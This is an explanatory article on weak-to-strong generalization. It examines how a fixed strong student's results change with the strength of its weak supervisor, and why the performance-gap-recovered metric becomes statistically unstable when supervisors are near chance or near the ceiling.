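# How the Strength of the Weak Supervisor Affects Weak-to-Strong Generalization

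## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's answers, some of them wrong, and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They had small language models label examples, then trained much larger models on those labels. In nearly every pairing, the larger model (the strong student) outperformed the smaller one (its weak supervisor). The size of the student's advantage depends on both models. A supervisor may be barely better than chance or nearly as capable as the student, and the quality of its labels varies accordingly.

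The experiment is an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Companies train AI assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the well-rated kind more likely. This method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no reviewer could reliably check for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls people in that position "weak supervisors". Superhuman models were not available for study, so the team had a small model take the human's place and supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same code example and adds that the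 problem may not stay theoretical for much longer, given how much code models already write.

### The three models

The experiment needs a dataset with known correct answers. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, and turned each into a two-class problem. An example might be a science question with a proposed answer, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. They balanced the classes in the test data, so guessing scores 50 percent. They also split each dataset in half, keeping examples that shared a question or a passage in the same half.

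The researchers start with a small pretrained model, which has learned to predict text in general but has not been trained on the task. They finetune it, or train it further, on the first half of the data with the correct labels. This finetuned model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the second half are the weak labels. They split the data because a model can memorise answers it has trained on, and its labels for those examples would make it look more capable than it is.

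Next, a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on the second half using only the weak labels. Each language-task student made at most two passes through the data. The researchers chose when to stop training by checking the student against weak labels on examples they had set aside, because nobody supervising a superhuman model would have correct labels.

Last, the researchers train a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what this model can do with perfect supervision. The researchers score all three models against the correct answers on the same test set.

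They also ran the procedure on two other kinds of data. One was chess puzzles, in which the model has to produce the best move. They used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing. The other came from the training of ChatGPT's reward model, a model that predicts which of two responses a human rater preferred.

These models date from 2023 and newer systems have long surpassed them, but researchers still use the design. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated it using Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement.

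### Gain and performance gap recovered

The simplest measure of success is the gain over the supervisor, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, in percentage points. Burns and colleagues mostly report a ratio instead, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}
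$$

The numerator is the student's gain over its supervisor, and the denominator is the largest gain one would normally expect. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100 percent.

A side experiment with images falls in the middle of the range. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6 percent of the test pictures correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of a ResNet-50 network, which had learned from unlabelled images through a method called DINO. The student reached 60.7 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7 percent when trained on correct labels. It therefore gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58 percent. The gain and the PGR are both easy to interpret here, but PGR can be very misleading when the supervisor is close to guessing or close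 to the ceiling.

EleutherAI computes the same ratio from the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Its PGR values are therefore not directly comparable with those computed from accuracy.

### Why a student might beat its supervisor, or merely imitate it

Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones. A student that matched the supervisor's labels perfectly on new examples would have exactly the supervisor's accuracy, and Burns and colleagues expect this outcome with infinite weakly labelled data. For this reason, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it counterintuitive that the student outperforms its supervisor.

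The opposing argument is that a model that can write complicated code probably already has, from pretraining, some internal representation of whether a piece of code does what the user wanted. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing distinctions to use, rather than teach it a new skill, and fairly unreliable labels may be enough for that. EleutherAI offers a Bayesian version of this argument. The weak labels alone are better evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics produced them. But the student starts with a higher prior on the truth, and a short finetuning run may not overturn it.

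Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining by using hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through pretraining) as students. The checkpoints came from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition in between. The paper also proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that a student starting from random weights learns essentially nothing of a hard task from a limited number of examples, even with correct labels. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical work obtains weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization (constraints that stop a model from fitting its data too closely). So pretraining looks like the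 main explanation for language models, but not the only possible one. Their proof also assumes that the supervisor stays better than random by a fixed margin, so it does not cover labels that are no better than random.

In practice, students repeat some of their supervisor's mistakes and avoid others. Burns and colleagues found that in many cases students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have repeated some of its mistakes. Which mistakes a student repeats depends on whether they follow a pattern it can learn.

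The experiment may overstate how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that future models will have absorbed enormous amounts of human writing and may imitate human errors much more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones. They also note that the pretraining text probably contained material close to many of the test tasks, which would make the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

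### Hard labels, soft labels and the confidence loss

A weak label can be soft or hard. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.7 to "correct", the soft label is 0.7 and the hard label is 1, the more likely class. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and hard labels for chess, where each label was the move the supervisor rated most likely.

The choice between soft and hard labels matters more as the supervisor gets worse. A model is well calibrated if its answers given at 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were usually well calibrated. In a two-class task, a well-calibrated supervisor with 55 percent accuracy therefore gives soft labels that are mostly close to 0.5. These labels show the student how uncertain the supervisor is, and rounding them to hard labels removes that information.

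Naive finetuning trains the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss, cross-entropy, and no correction for their errors. Write $f(x)$ for the probability the student assigns to class 1 on input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ for the weak label. The loss on that example is

$$
\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) = -f_w(x)\log f(x) - (1 - f_w(x))\log(1 - f(x)),
$$

which is smallest when $f(x)$ equals $f_w(x)$. Lower loss on the weak labels therefore means closer imitation.

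The confidence loss adds a second term:

$$
L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x)).
$$

Here $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction turned into a hard label, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The intuition is that the student should be able to keep its own prediction when there is good reason for it to differ from the weak label.

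The new loss is algebraically the same as training on a blend of the two labels. If the weak label is 0.3, which leans towards "incorrect", and the student puts 0.9 on "correct", the student's prediction becomes a hard label of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the blended target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which leans towards "correct". Burns and colleagues set $t$ so that half of each batch of examples fell above it, which relies on knowing that the classes are balanced. They raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student follows the weak labels almost entirely at first.

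With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It slightly hurt results with smaller students. At a much smaller scale, EleutherAI found that it beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing a result obtained with the confidence loss to one from naive finetuning does not isolate the effect of the supervisor, because the training loss also differs.

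### Changing the supervisor and leaving the student alone

The question here is what happens when the student stays fixed and only the supervisor's strength varies. Enlarging the student while keeping the same supervisor is a different experiment, although it also changes the gap between them.

PGR can change with the student even when the supervisor stays the same. In their image experiment, Burns and colleagues kept AlexNet as the supervisor and replaced the ResNet-50 student with a more capable network, ViT-B/8. The ceiling rose from 63.7 to 74.9 percent and the student's accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2. Its gain over the supervisor nearly doubled, to 7.6 points, but PGR fell from about 58 percent to 41.5. Changing the student changes the ceiling, the knowledge gained in pretraining, how easily the student imitates errors, and the zero-shot baseline, which is the accuracy a model reaches from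 a prompt alone, before any training on the task. With a fixed student, these stay constant and only the number and kind of errors in the labels can vary.

PGR rose with the size of the supervisor on both the language tasks and chess. With a larger student, it rose on the language tasks but fell on chess. Narrowing the gap by using a larger supervisor therefore raised PGR in both settings, while narrowing it by using a smaller student lowered PGR on the language tasks and raised it on chess. The width of the gap alone is not enough to predict how much of it a student will recover.

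Supervisor strength means the supervisor's accuracy on the task, relative to chance and the strong model's ceiling. Model size is only a proxy, since the same small model can be close to guessing on one dataset and close to the student on another. It is useful to distinguish three ranges: near-chance supervisors just above guessing, mid-strength supervisors well away from both chance and the ceiling, and near-peer supervisors just below the ceiling. The figures below are illustrative and assume a balanced two-class task on which the student's ceiling is 90 percent. The edge over chance is the supervisor's accuracy minus the 50 percent expected from guessing.

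| Supervisor | Accuracy | Edge over chance | Distance to the ceiling | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-chance | 55% | 5 points | 35 points | 450 |
| Mid-strength | 72% | 22 points | 18 points | 280 |
| Near-peer | 87% | 37 points | 3 points | 130 |

The boundaries between the ranges are approximate, and the percentages vary by task. A chess puzzle position may allow dozens of legal moves, so even a supervisor with 20 percent accuracy does far better than guessing.

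Supervisors with the same accuracy can also produce students of very different quality. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, hold the student fixed and compare supervisors mathematically, using squared error. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group, better than its supervisors, and 6 with the other, worse than its supervisors. The result depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors, because training filters out those it can't. The proof covers linear students, not full finetuning of a language model, and it doesn't show how often such differences occur in practice.

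Experimenters also have practical reasons to avoid supervisors that are very weak or nearly as strong as the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat with the larger Qwen3-4B-Base partly because the small model did better than random on their tasks and there was a substantial gap between the two models. This makes sense for comparing training methods, but it leaves out supervisors at both extremes.

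## Why performance gap recovered misleads at the extremes

PGR has very different denominators for supervisors of different strengths. If the ceiling is 90 percent, the gap is 40 points for a supervisor at chance (50 percent) and 2 points for one at 88 percent. A student that beats its supervisor by one point therefore has a PGR of 0.025 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes PGR by the same amounts.

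PGR is still the usual score. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls it "a commonly adopted criterion", and Anthropic used it in 2026 to compare how well human researchers and Claude agents improved training methods. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Both scores come from one pair of models with a substantial performance gap, so noise in the denominator was probably not a serious problem. But a study that varies the supervisor will usually include some small gaps.

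### How measurement error enters the ratio

All three accuracies in PGR are estimates. For a standard error of one percentage point, the test set needs 2,500 examples if the model's true accuracy is 50 percent, and 900 if it is 90 percent. Training adds more variation, because a different random seed produces a slightly different model.

Write $s$, $w$ and $c$ for the accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling, $G = c - w$ for the gap, and $P = (s-w)/G$ for PGR. The derivatives give the effect of a small error in each accuracy:

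$$
\frac{\partial P}{\partial s} = \frac{1}{G}, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = -\frac{1-P}{G}, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial c} = -\frac{P}{G}.
$$

If the three errors are independent, their squared contributions add up, and the approximate standard error is

$$
\text{SE}(P) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\text{var}(s) + (1-P)^2\,\text{var}(w) + P^2\,\text{var}(c)}.
$$

Errors in the measured scores of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling all affect PGR through the factor $1/G$. The student's error has full weight at any PGR, while the supervisor's matters most when PGR is near 0 and the ceiling's when PGR is near 1.

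If each accuracy has a standard error of one point and the PGR is 0.5, the square root is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} \approx 1.22$ points. With a supervisor at 50 percent and a ceiling at 90, dividing by the 40-point gap gives the PGR a standard error of about 0.03. With a supervisor at 88 percent, the gap is only 2 points, so the same measurement error in the accuracies gives a standard error of about 0.61, which is larger than the PGR itself.

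The image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor shows the same effect in real data. Burns and colleagues tested on 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the PGR would be about 0.08 for the ResNet-50 student (PGR 0.58) and about 0.03 for the ViT-B/8 student (PGR 0.42). The ResNet-50 figure is less certain because its performance gap is 7 points, compared with 18 for ViT-B/8.

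Published error margins for PGR can leave out variation in the supervisor and the ceiling. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 77.5 percent, plus or minus 0.9 points, and a PGR of 0.421, plus or minus 0.042. The ceiling is 89.8 percent, which implies a supervisor at about 68.6 percent and a gap of 21.2 points. Since 0.9 divided by 21.2 is 0.042, the PGR margin seems to cover only variation in the student. If the supervisor and the ceiling varied as much as the student did, the margin would be about 0.052. The difference is modest here, but with a gap of 2 points, the student's variation alone would give PGR a margin of 0.45.

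Researchers normally test all three models on the same examples, which reduces the standard error. If the test set happens to be easy, all three accuracies rise together and much of the error cancels. In the simplest case, where the three errors have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 0.61 to 0.43, and 0.8 would reduce it to 0.27.

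The correlation depends on how often the models are right and wrong on the same examples. Suppose that, on 1,000 test examples, only the ceiling model is right on 40 and only the supervisor is right on 20. Their accuracies then differ by 2 points. Comparing the models example by example gives this gap a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for independent test sets, but the gap is still only about 2.6 standard errors from zero. Sharing a test set also doesn't reduce variation between training runs, which experimenters can only measure by repeating the training.

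### When the gap is too small to divide by

The formula assumes that errors are small compared with the gap $G$, so that PGR changes almost linearly with them. This assumption fails once the gap is within a few standard errors of zero. The measured gap can then fall very close to zero, which makes PGR extremely large, or have the wrong sign, which flips the sign of PGR. If the errors are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, PGR has no finite mean or variance. This doesn't matter in practice when the gap is large, because measured gaps near zero are then very rare. When the gap is small, the average of many repeated PGR values may never converge.

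The statistician Edgar Fieller developed a method that avoids the division. If the true PGR is $p$, then $s - w - p(c - w)$ equals zero for the true accuracies. For each candidate $p$, the method computes this quantity from the measured accuracies and checks whether it lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The values of $p$ that pass form the 95 percent confidence interval.

The table compares Fieller's interval with the usual one, PGR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes a measured ceiling of 90 percent, a measured PGR of 0.5, and independent errors, each with a standard error of one point.

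| Supervisor | Student | Gap | Standard error of PGR | Usual 95% interval | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 40 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 70% | 80% | 20 | 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 86% | 88% | 4 | 0.31 | −0.10 to 1.10 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| 88% | 89% | 2 | 0.61 | −0.70 to 1.70 | any value |

With a supervisor at 88 percent, the test rejects no value of PGR, yet the usual formula still produces a finite interval. Fieller's interval has two finite ends only when the gap differs significantly from zero, which in this example means at least about 2.8 points. An experimenter can therefore check whether the gap is large enough before computing PGR.

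### Negative values, values above 1 and changes of sign

When the measured ceiling is above the supervisor, a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor, but the size of the PGR is a poor measure of how much worse. A student one point below its supervisor has a PGR of −0.025 if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 40 points, and −5 if the gap is 0.2 points.

The sign of PGR is misleading when the measured ceiling falls below the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor scores 88.4 percent and the measured ceiling is 88.0 percent, a student that scores 89.2 percent beats both, but its PGR is 0.8 / (−0.4) = −2. A student that scores 87.6 percent is worse than both, and its PGR is +2. Averaging PGR over tasks would count the second student's failure as a success. This need not be rare. If the true gap is 2 points and each accuracy has an independent standard error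 of one point, the measured ceiling falls below the supervisor about 8 percent of the time.

A PGR above 1 means the student outscored the measured ceiling. With a near-peer supervisor, noise can easily cause this. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test data makes it more likely. Burns and colleagues warn that the best test accuracies in their analysis of overfitting may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy. Overstating the student's accuracy by one point adds 0.025 to PGR when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 40 points, and 0.5 when the gap is 2 points.

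But some students may really exceed the ceiling. Li and Cai show that, for some linear learners, errors in the weak labels can partly cancel a bias in the student's own training. Consider a student whose training shrinks every prediction to 80 percent of its label. If the truth is 10, the student predicts 8 when trained on correct labels and 10.4 when trained on a weak label of 13. The squared errors are 9 for the supervisor, 4 for the ceiling and 0.16 for the student, so PGR is about 1.8 even without noise. A PGR above 1 is therefore not automatically a mistake, though nobody has shown that finetuned language models benefit in this way.

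### Choosing the ceiling

The strong ceiling can change with the training procedure. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-model students extra training on the text of the conversations, they did the same for the ceiling model, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, part of the apparent improvement would have come from comparing students that had the extra training with a ceiling model that didn't.

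*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) applies the PGR formula to reasoning problems, calling it Reasoning Gap Recovered. Its ceiling is the same student trained by reinforcement learning, while the weakly supervised student learns by imitating the weaker model's written reasoning. The paper allows for students that exceed this ceiling. Comparing imitation with the more resource-intensive reinforcement learning is reasonable, but a score of 1 no longer represents perfect supervision.

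Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the usual ceiling is too low. They averaged 180 training runs, covering 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The untrained students scored 75.1 percent. Compared with that baseline, the supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, the trained students 7.4 points higher and the usual ceiling 11.2 points higher. They propose a ceiling that also includes what the supervisor knows but the ceiling model doesn't, which is 14.1 points above the baseline. With this higher ceiling, PGR computed from the averages falls from 0.46 to 0.33 for the same models.

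The evidence is that trained students were right on 42.2 percent of the test examples that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs, since two copies of a model rarely make exactly the same errors. Counting an example as achievable whenever either model gets it right also sets the ceiling too high when the supervisor is very weak. On a two-class task, a supervisor that guesses at random would raise a ceiling of 90 percent to 95 percent, because it would be right by luck on half of the ceiling model's errors.

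### Why a near-chance supervisor gives a steady but insensitive ratio

With a near-chance supervisor, PGR is stable only if the ceiling is well above chance. If the task is hard for the student too, the supervisor might score 51 percent and the ceiling 53. PGR then divides by a gap of only 2 points, which makes it as unreliable as it is for a near-peer supervisor on an easier task.

When the ceiling is high, PGR is steady, but small gains barely change it. If the supervisor scores 51 percent, the student 53 and the ceiling 90, PGR is 2/39, or about 0.05, even though the student's edge over chance (50 percent) is three times its supervisor's. A value so close to zero could easily be mistaken for no effect, but the two-point gain might be well established on a large enough test set. PGR also includes what the student could already do before training, so a high value doesn't show that the labels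 taught it anything.

With a 90 percent ceiling, the gap shrinks only from 40 to 35 points as supervisor accuracy rises from 50 to 55 percent. PGR is therefore close to the raw gain divided by a constant, and it adds little information beyond the gain.

### Medians and excluded datasets

Burns and colleagues plot the median PGR over their 22 language tasks. The median is a better choice than the mean because one or two extreme ratios hardly affect it. It works less well when most tasks in a group have small gaps, because the middle values are then unreliable too. The median also doesn't show how many students did worse than their supervisors. Readers can't calculate the median PGR from the median accuracies, since the task with the median accuracy may not have the median PGR. The paper plots accuracy for every dataset but labels the datasets with numbers instead of names, so readers can see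 how much the tasks differ but can't identify them.

EleutherAI instead left out datasets with almost no gap. It dropped four of its 25 datasets, three on ethics and one on elementary science (OpenBookQA), because all three models had an area under the ROC curve above 0.999 on them. The gap was therefore less than 0.001, and PGR would have been meaningless.

Dropping the saturated datasets was sensible, but it also removes near-peer supervisors, which a study of supervisor strength needs. The rule also catches small gaps only when scores are near perfect. If the supervisor and the ceiling both scored 0.80, the denominator would be just as small, but the dataset would stay in. A rule based on the size of the gap relative to its standard error would cover both cases, provided the researchers set it before looking at the student's results. Excluding datasets because their PGR is extreme would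 be worse, since a strongly negative value may be a real failure. EleutherAI cut some extremely low values off one plot, but only for display, and told readers so.

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with cross-entropy using two paired tests, and the results were inconclusive. A t-test, which is based on the mean difference, gave a p-value of 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks and so limits the influence of outliers, gave 0.079. Reporting both lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on a few unusual datasets.

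### Alternatives to PGR

Recent papers have more often added to PGR or changed its ceiling than abandoned it. The most obvious alternative is the raw gain, and another is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student removes, $(s-w)/(100-w)$ with accuracies in percent. The table shows all three measures for the same invented results, with a ceiling of 90 percent. Standard errors are in brackets, again assuming independent errors of one point in each accuracy.

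| Supervisor | Student | Gain in points | PGR | Share of supervisor errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 10 (1.4) | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.22 (0.03) |
| 72% | 80% | 8 (1.4) | 0.44 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.04) |
| 87% | 89% | 2 (1.4) | 0.67 (0.42) | 0.15 (0.10) |

As the supervisor improves, the gain falls, PGR rises and the share of errors removed peaks in the middle. Weak, strong or mid-strength supervisors could therefore each appear to work best, depending on the measure. PGR may rise with supervisor strength because its denominator shrinks rather than because the student benefits more.

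In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study linear regression, with PGR defined by squared error and a student that stops training at the best moment. They prove that PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's training data grow, provided that both models can represent the task. But the supervisor's error approaches zero at the same time, and the student can't gain more than that error, so the improvement shrinks to zero as PGR approaches 1.

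The standard error of the raw gain doesn't grow as the gap closes, and a positive gain always means that the student outperformed its supervisor. But raw gain takes no account of how much improvement was possible. With a ceiling of 90 percent, a gain of 2 points is most of the improvement available with a supervisor at 87 percent, but very little of what is available with one at 55 percent. Li and Cai also prove that choosing the supervisor with the largest gain can produce a worse student. For example, under the same ceiling, a supervisor at 60 percent whose student reaches 75 produces a gain of 15 points, while one at 80 percent whose student reaches 85 produces a gain of 5. The second student is better, even though its gain is smaller and PGR is 0.5 for both. When the student model is fixed, its final accuracy is enough to rank the supervisors.

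**Distance to the ceiling.** *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports how many points the student falls short of a ceiling model. On data like its training data, the paper's best method beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points. That would be a PGR of about 1.01 if the supervisor were 10 points below the ceiling, and 1.11 if it were one point below. On a new kind of data, the same method fell 5.45 points short, but only 0.23 points came from using weak labels. The rest came from the change of data, which also hurt a model trained on correct labels. Distance to the ceiling avoids dividing by a small number, but it leaves out the supervisor's accuracy, so a student can score well just by matching a supervisor that is already close to the ceiling.

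**The share of supervisor errors removed** uses the supervisor's error rate as its denominator. With a 90 percent ceiling, that rate is at least 10 points for any supervisor at or below the ceiling, so the measure is much steadier than PGR for near-peer supervisors. It still becomes unstable when the supervisor is almost perfect. It also doesn't show how much the student could have achieved. If the supervisor is at 87 percent, even a student that reaches the ceiling removes only 23 percent of the errors. Finally, the measure counts only the net change in errors, so a student that corrects 60 of its supervisor's errors and makes 50 new ones gets the same score as one that corrects 10 and makes none.

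*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) keeps performance gap recovered (PGR) and adds an outperforming ratio, which compares the weakly supervised student with the same strong model trained directly on the limited correct labels available. A value below 1 means that training directly on those labels would have worked better and taken fewer resources. The ratio helps in choosing between the two training methods, but it depends on how many correct labels there are and doesn't show whether the student beat its supervisor.

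A researcher can add up the gains over all tasks and divide by the sum of the gaps, instead of averaging the PGR of each task. Suppose one task has a gain of 15 points and a gap of 30, and another has a loss of 1 point and a gap of 1. Their PGR values are 0.5 and −1, with a mean of −0.25, but the pooled ratio is 14/31, or 0.45. Pooling also reduces noise. For 22 independent tasks, each with a gap of 2 points and a standard error of 0.61 in its PGR, the pooled standard error is about 0.13. However, tasks with large gaps dominate the total, so a good result with weak supervisors can hide a failure with strong ones. Pooling separately within each range of supervisor strength avoids this. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* has a related problem when one student learns from several supervisors, because it averages the PGR for each one. The supervisor closest to the ceiling has the smallest gap, so its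 PGR has the most influence on any change in the average.

A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new test set, with replacement, from the original examples and recalculates the result each time. Using the same drawn examples for all three models preserves the correlation between their errors. The spread of the results gives an interval for PGR or any of the other measures. This interval doesn't capture variation between training runs, and it applies only to the task tested. Bootstrapping also doesn't fix PGR when its denominator, the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor, is tiny. Some resamples will put the ceiling below the supervisor, yet the middle 95 percent of the ratios can still form an interval that looks reasonable. Reporting how often the gap was zero or negative would warn readers of this problem.

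## What happens to a fixed student as its supervisor gets stronger

Experimenters can weaken a supervisor by using a smaller model, training it on less data, stopping its training early, hiding some of its input features, flipping some of its labels, or replacing it with a less skilled person. These methods all lower its accuracy but produce different kinds of errors, so two experiments that cover the same range of supervisor accuracy can give different results for the student.

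### Ways to vary the supervisor's strength

Researchers most often vary a supervisor's strength by changing its model size. Burns and colleagues used models that had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4 and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. A small model is likely to fail on examples that need knowledge it lacks, so its errors tend to fall on the harder examples.

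Another way to vary the supervisor's strength is to keep the same model and train it on fewer correct labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained supervisors on anywhere from a sixteenth to half of a preference dataset, then hid the labels on the rest and used it to train the student. This changes the amount of student training data as well as the supervisor's strength. The supervisor trained on a sixteenth of the dataset labels the other 15/16 for the student, nearly twice as much as the supervisor trained on half.

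The number of weak labels matters because a student with enough of them ends up copying its supervisor. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) varied the amount of supervisor-labelled text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their supervisor outperformed it only when this text was limited. With enough of it, their loss rose back to the supervisor's. A curve of student accuracy against supervisor accuracy therefore holds only for a given number of labels, and with very many labels the student's gain over its supervisor would shrink towards zero at every supervisor strength.

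Stopping the supervisor's training early has much the same effect as giving it less data. In the linear model that Wu and colleagues analyse, the two are identical because the supervisor sees each example once. A supervisor stopped early has noisy estimates for the directions in which the data vary most and learns almost nothing about the minor ones. The student can filter out much of the noise, which brings it closer to what the supervisor would have learned from unlimited data. But if the supervisor lacks an important feature, it would be wrong even with unlimited data, and filtering out noise doesn't help with that error.

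Burns and colleagues compared hidden features with flipped labels on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers as one group of supervisors, using only some of the features in a larger model's internal representation. For comparison, they randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match each classifier's accuracy. Across the same range of supervisor accuracy, students trained on the classifiers' labels barely improved on their supervisors, while students trained on the randomly flipped labels improved substantially.

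Varying human skill would be the most relevant test, since the experiments are meant to simulate people supervising AI. Burns and colleagues suggest using labels from third-grade children for future work.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues plot student size on the horizontal axis and draw a separate line for each supervisor. Comparing the lines at a single student size shows the effect of the supervisor.

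| Task | PGR with the weakest supervisors | PGR with stronger supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | above 20% | often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero | above 40% when the gap in size is small |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | usually about 10% | almost never above 20% |

On the language tasks, PGR rose with supervisor size. The largest student had a median PGR of about 25 percent with the smallest supervisor. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, about half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor roughly at the level of GPT-2, so the smallest supervisor was presumably weaker than that. PGR can rise from 25 to 50 percent without the student gaining more points over its supervisor. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrank from 30 points to 15, the student would gain 7.5 points in both cases.

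Stronger supervisors also produced more accurate students when the researchers skipped finetuning and put five examples with weak labels in the student's prompt.

In chess, PGR rises much more steeply as the supervisor grows. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed about the same however large the student was, and Burns and colleagues found that some strong students did worse than the same model without any training on the puzzles. Because PGR increased so much with larger supervisors, it was attractive to train through several intermediate models instead of making one large jump, and doing so improved the chess results.

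The contrast between chess and the language tasks may partly come from differences in training. The chess students made five passes through hard labels without early stopping, while the language-task students made two passes through soft labels with early stopping. More passes and hard labels both push a student to imitate its supervisor, which would do the most damage when the supervisor is poor.

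In reward modeling, a better supervisor hardly changed PGR. If a student recovers 10 percent of the gap regardless of its supervisor, its gain shrinks in proportion to the gap, from 2 points when the gap is 20 points to half a point when it is 5. A higher PGR is possible on this task. It reached 30 to 40 percent when the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations and then chose the best stopping point using correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

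### Methods that help most when the supervisor is weak

The confidence loss flattens the curve for the language tasks because it raised median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 with the smallest supervisor. On many datasets the student recovered nearly all of the gap even with the smallest supervisors. When supervisor and student were close in size, the confidence loss sometimes made little difference or reduced accuracy.

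The formula suggests why the supervisor matters less. Once the weight $\alpha$ on the student's own prediction reaches 0.75, a hardened prediction of 1 makes the training target 0.75 plus a quarter of the weak label, so the target is at least 0.75 even if the weak label is 0. The weak label can then make the student less confident, but it can't by itself pull the target to the other class. (It can do so indirectly, because the threshold for hardening depends on the rest of the batch.) This helps if the student is right far more often than its supervisor, but if the supervisor is nearly as good, more of the labels that the student overrides are correct.

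Filtering the labels had a similar pattern. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70 to 80 percent.

*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a learned filter for selecting trustworthy weak labels. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the selected labels matched, and sometimes exceeded, students trained on correct labels. If that result holds for supervisors of very different accuracy, student accuracy would stay close to that of students trained on correct labels across most of the range of supervisor accuracy. The supervisor would then affect the student mainly through the number of trustworthy labels it could supply.

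### Three measures with three different shapes

Suppose that a student with a ceiling of 90 percent learns from each of four supervisors in turn. These figures are invented.

| Supervisor | Student | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 60% | 8 | 0.21 |
| 65% | 76% | 11 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 86% | 6 | 0.60 |
| 88% | 89.3% | 1.3 | 0.65 |

Student accuracy rises steadily and begins to level off near the ceiling. The gain is largest when the supervisor is at 65 percent. PGR rises quickly at first, then slowly.

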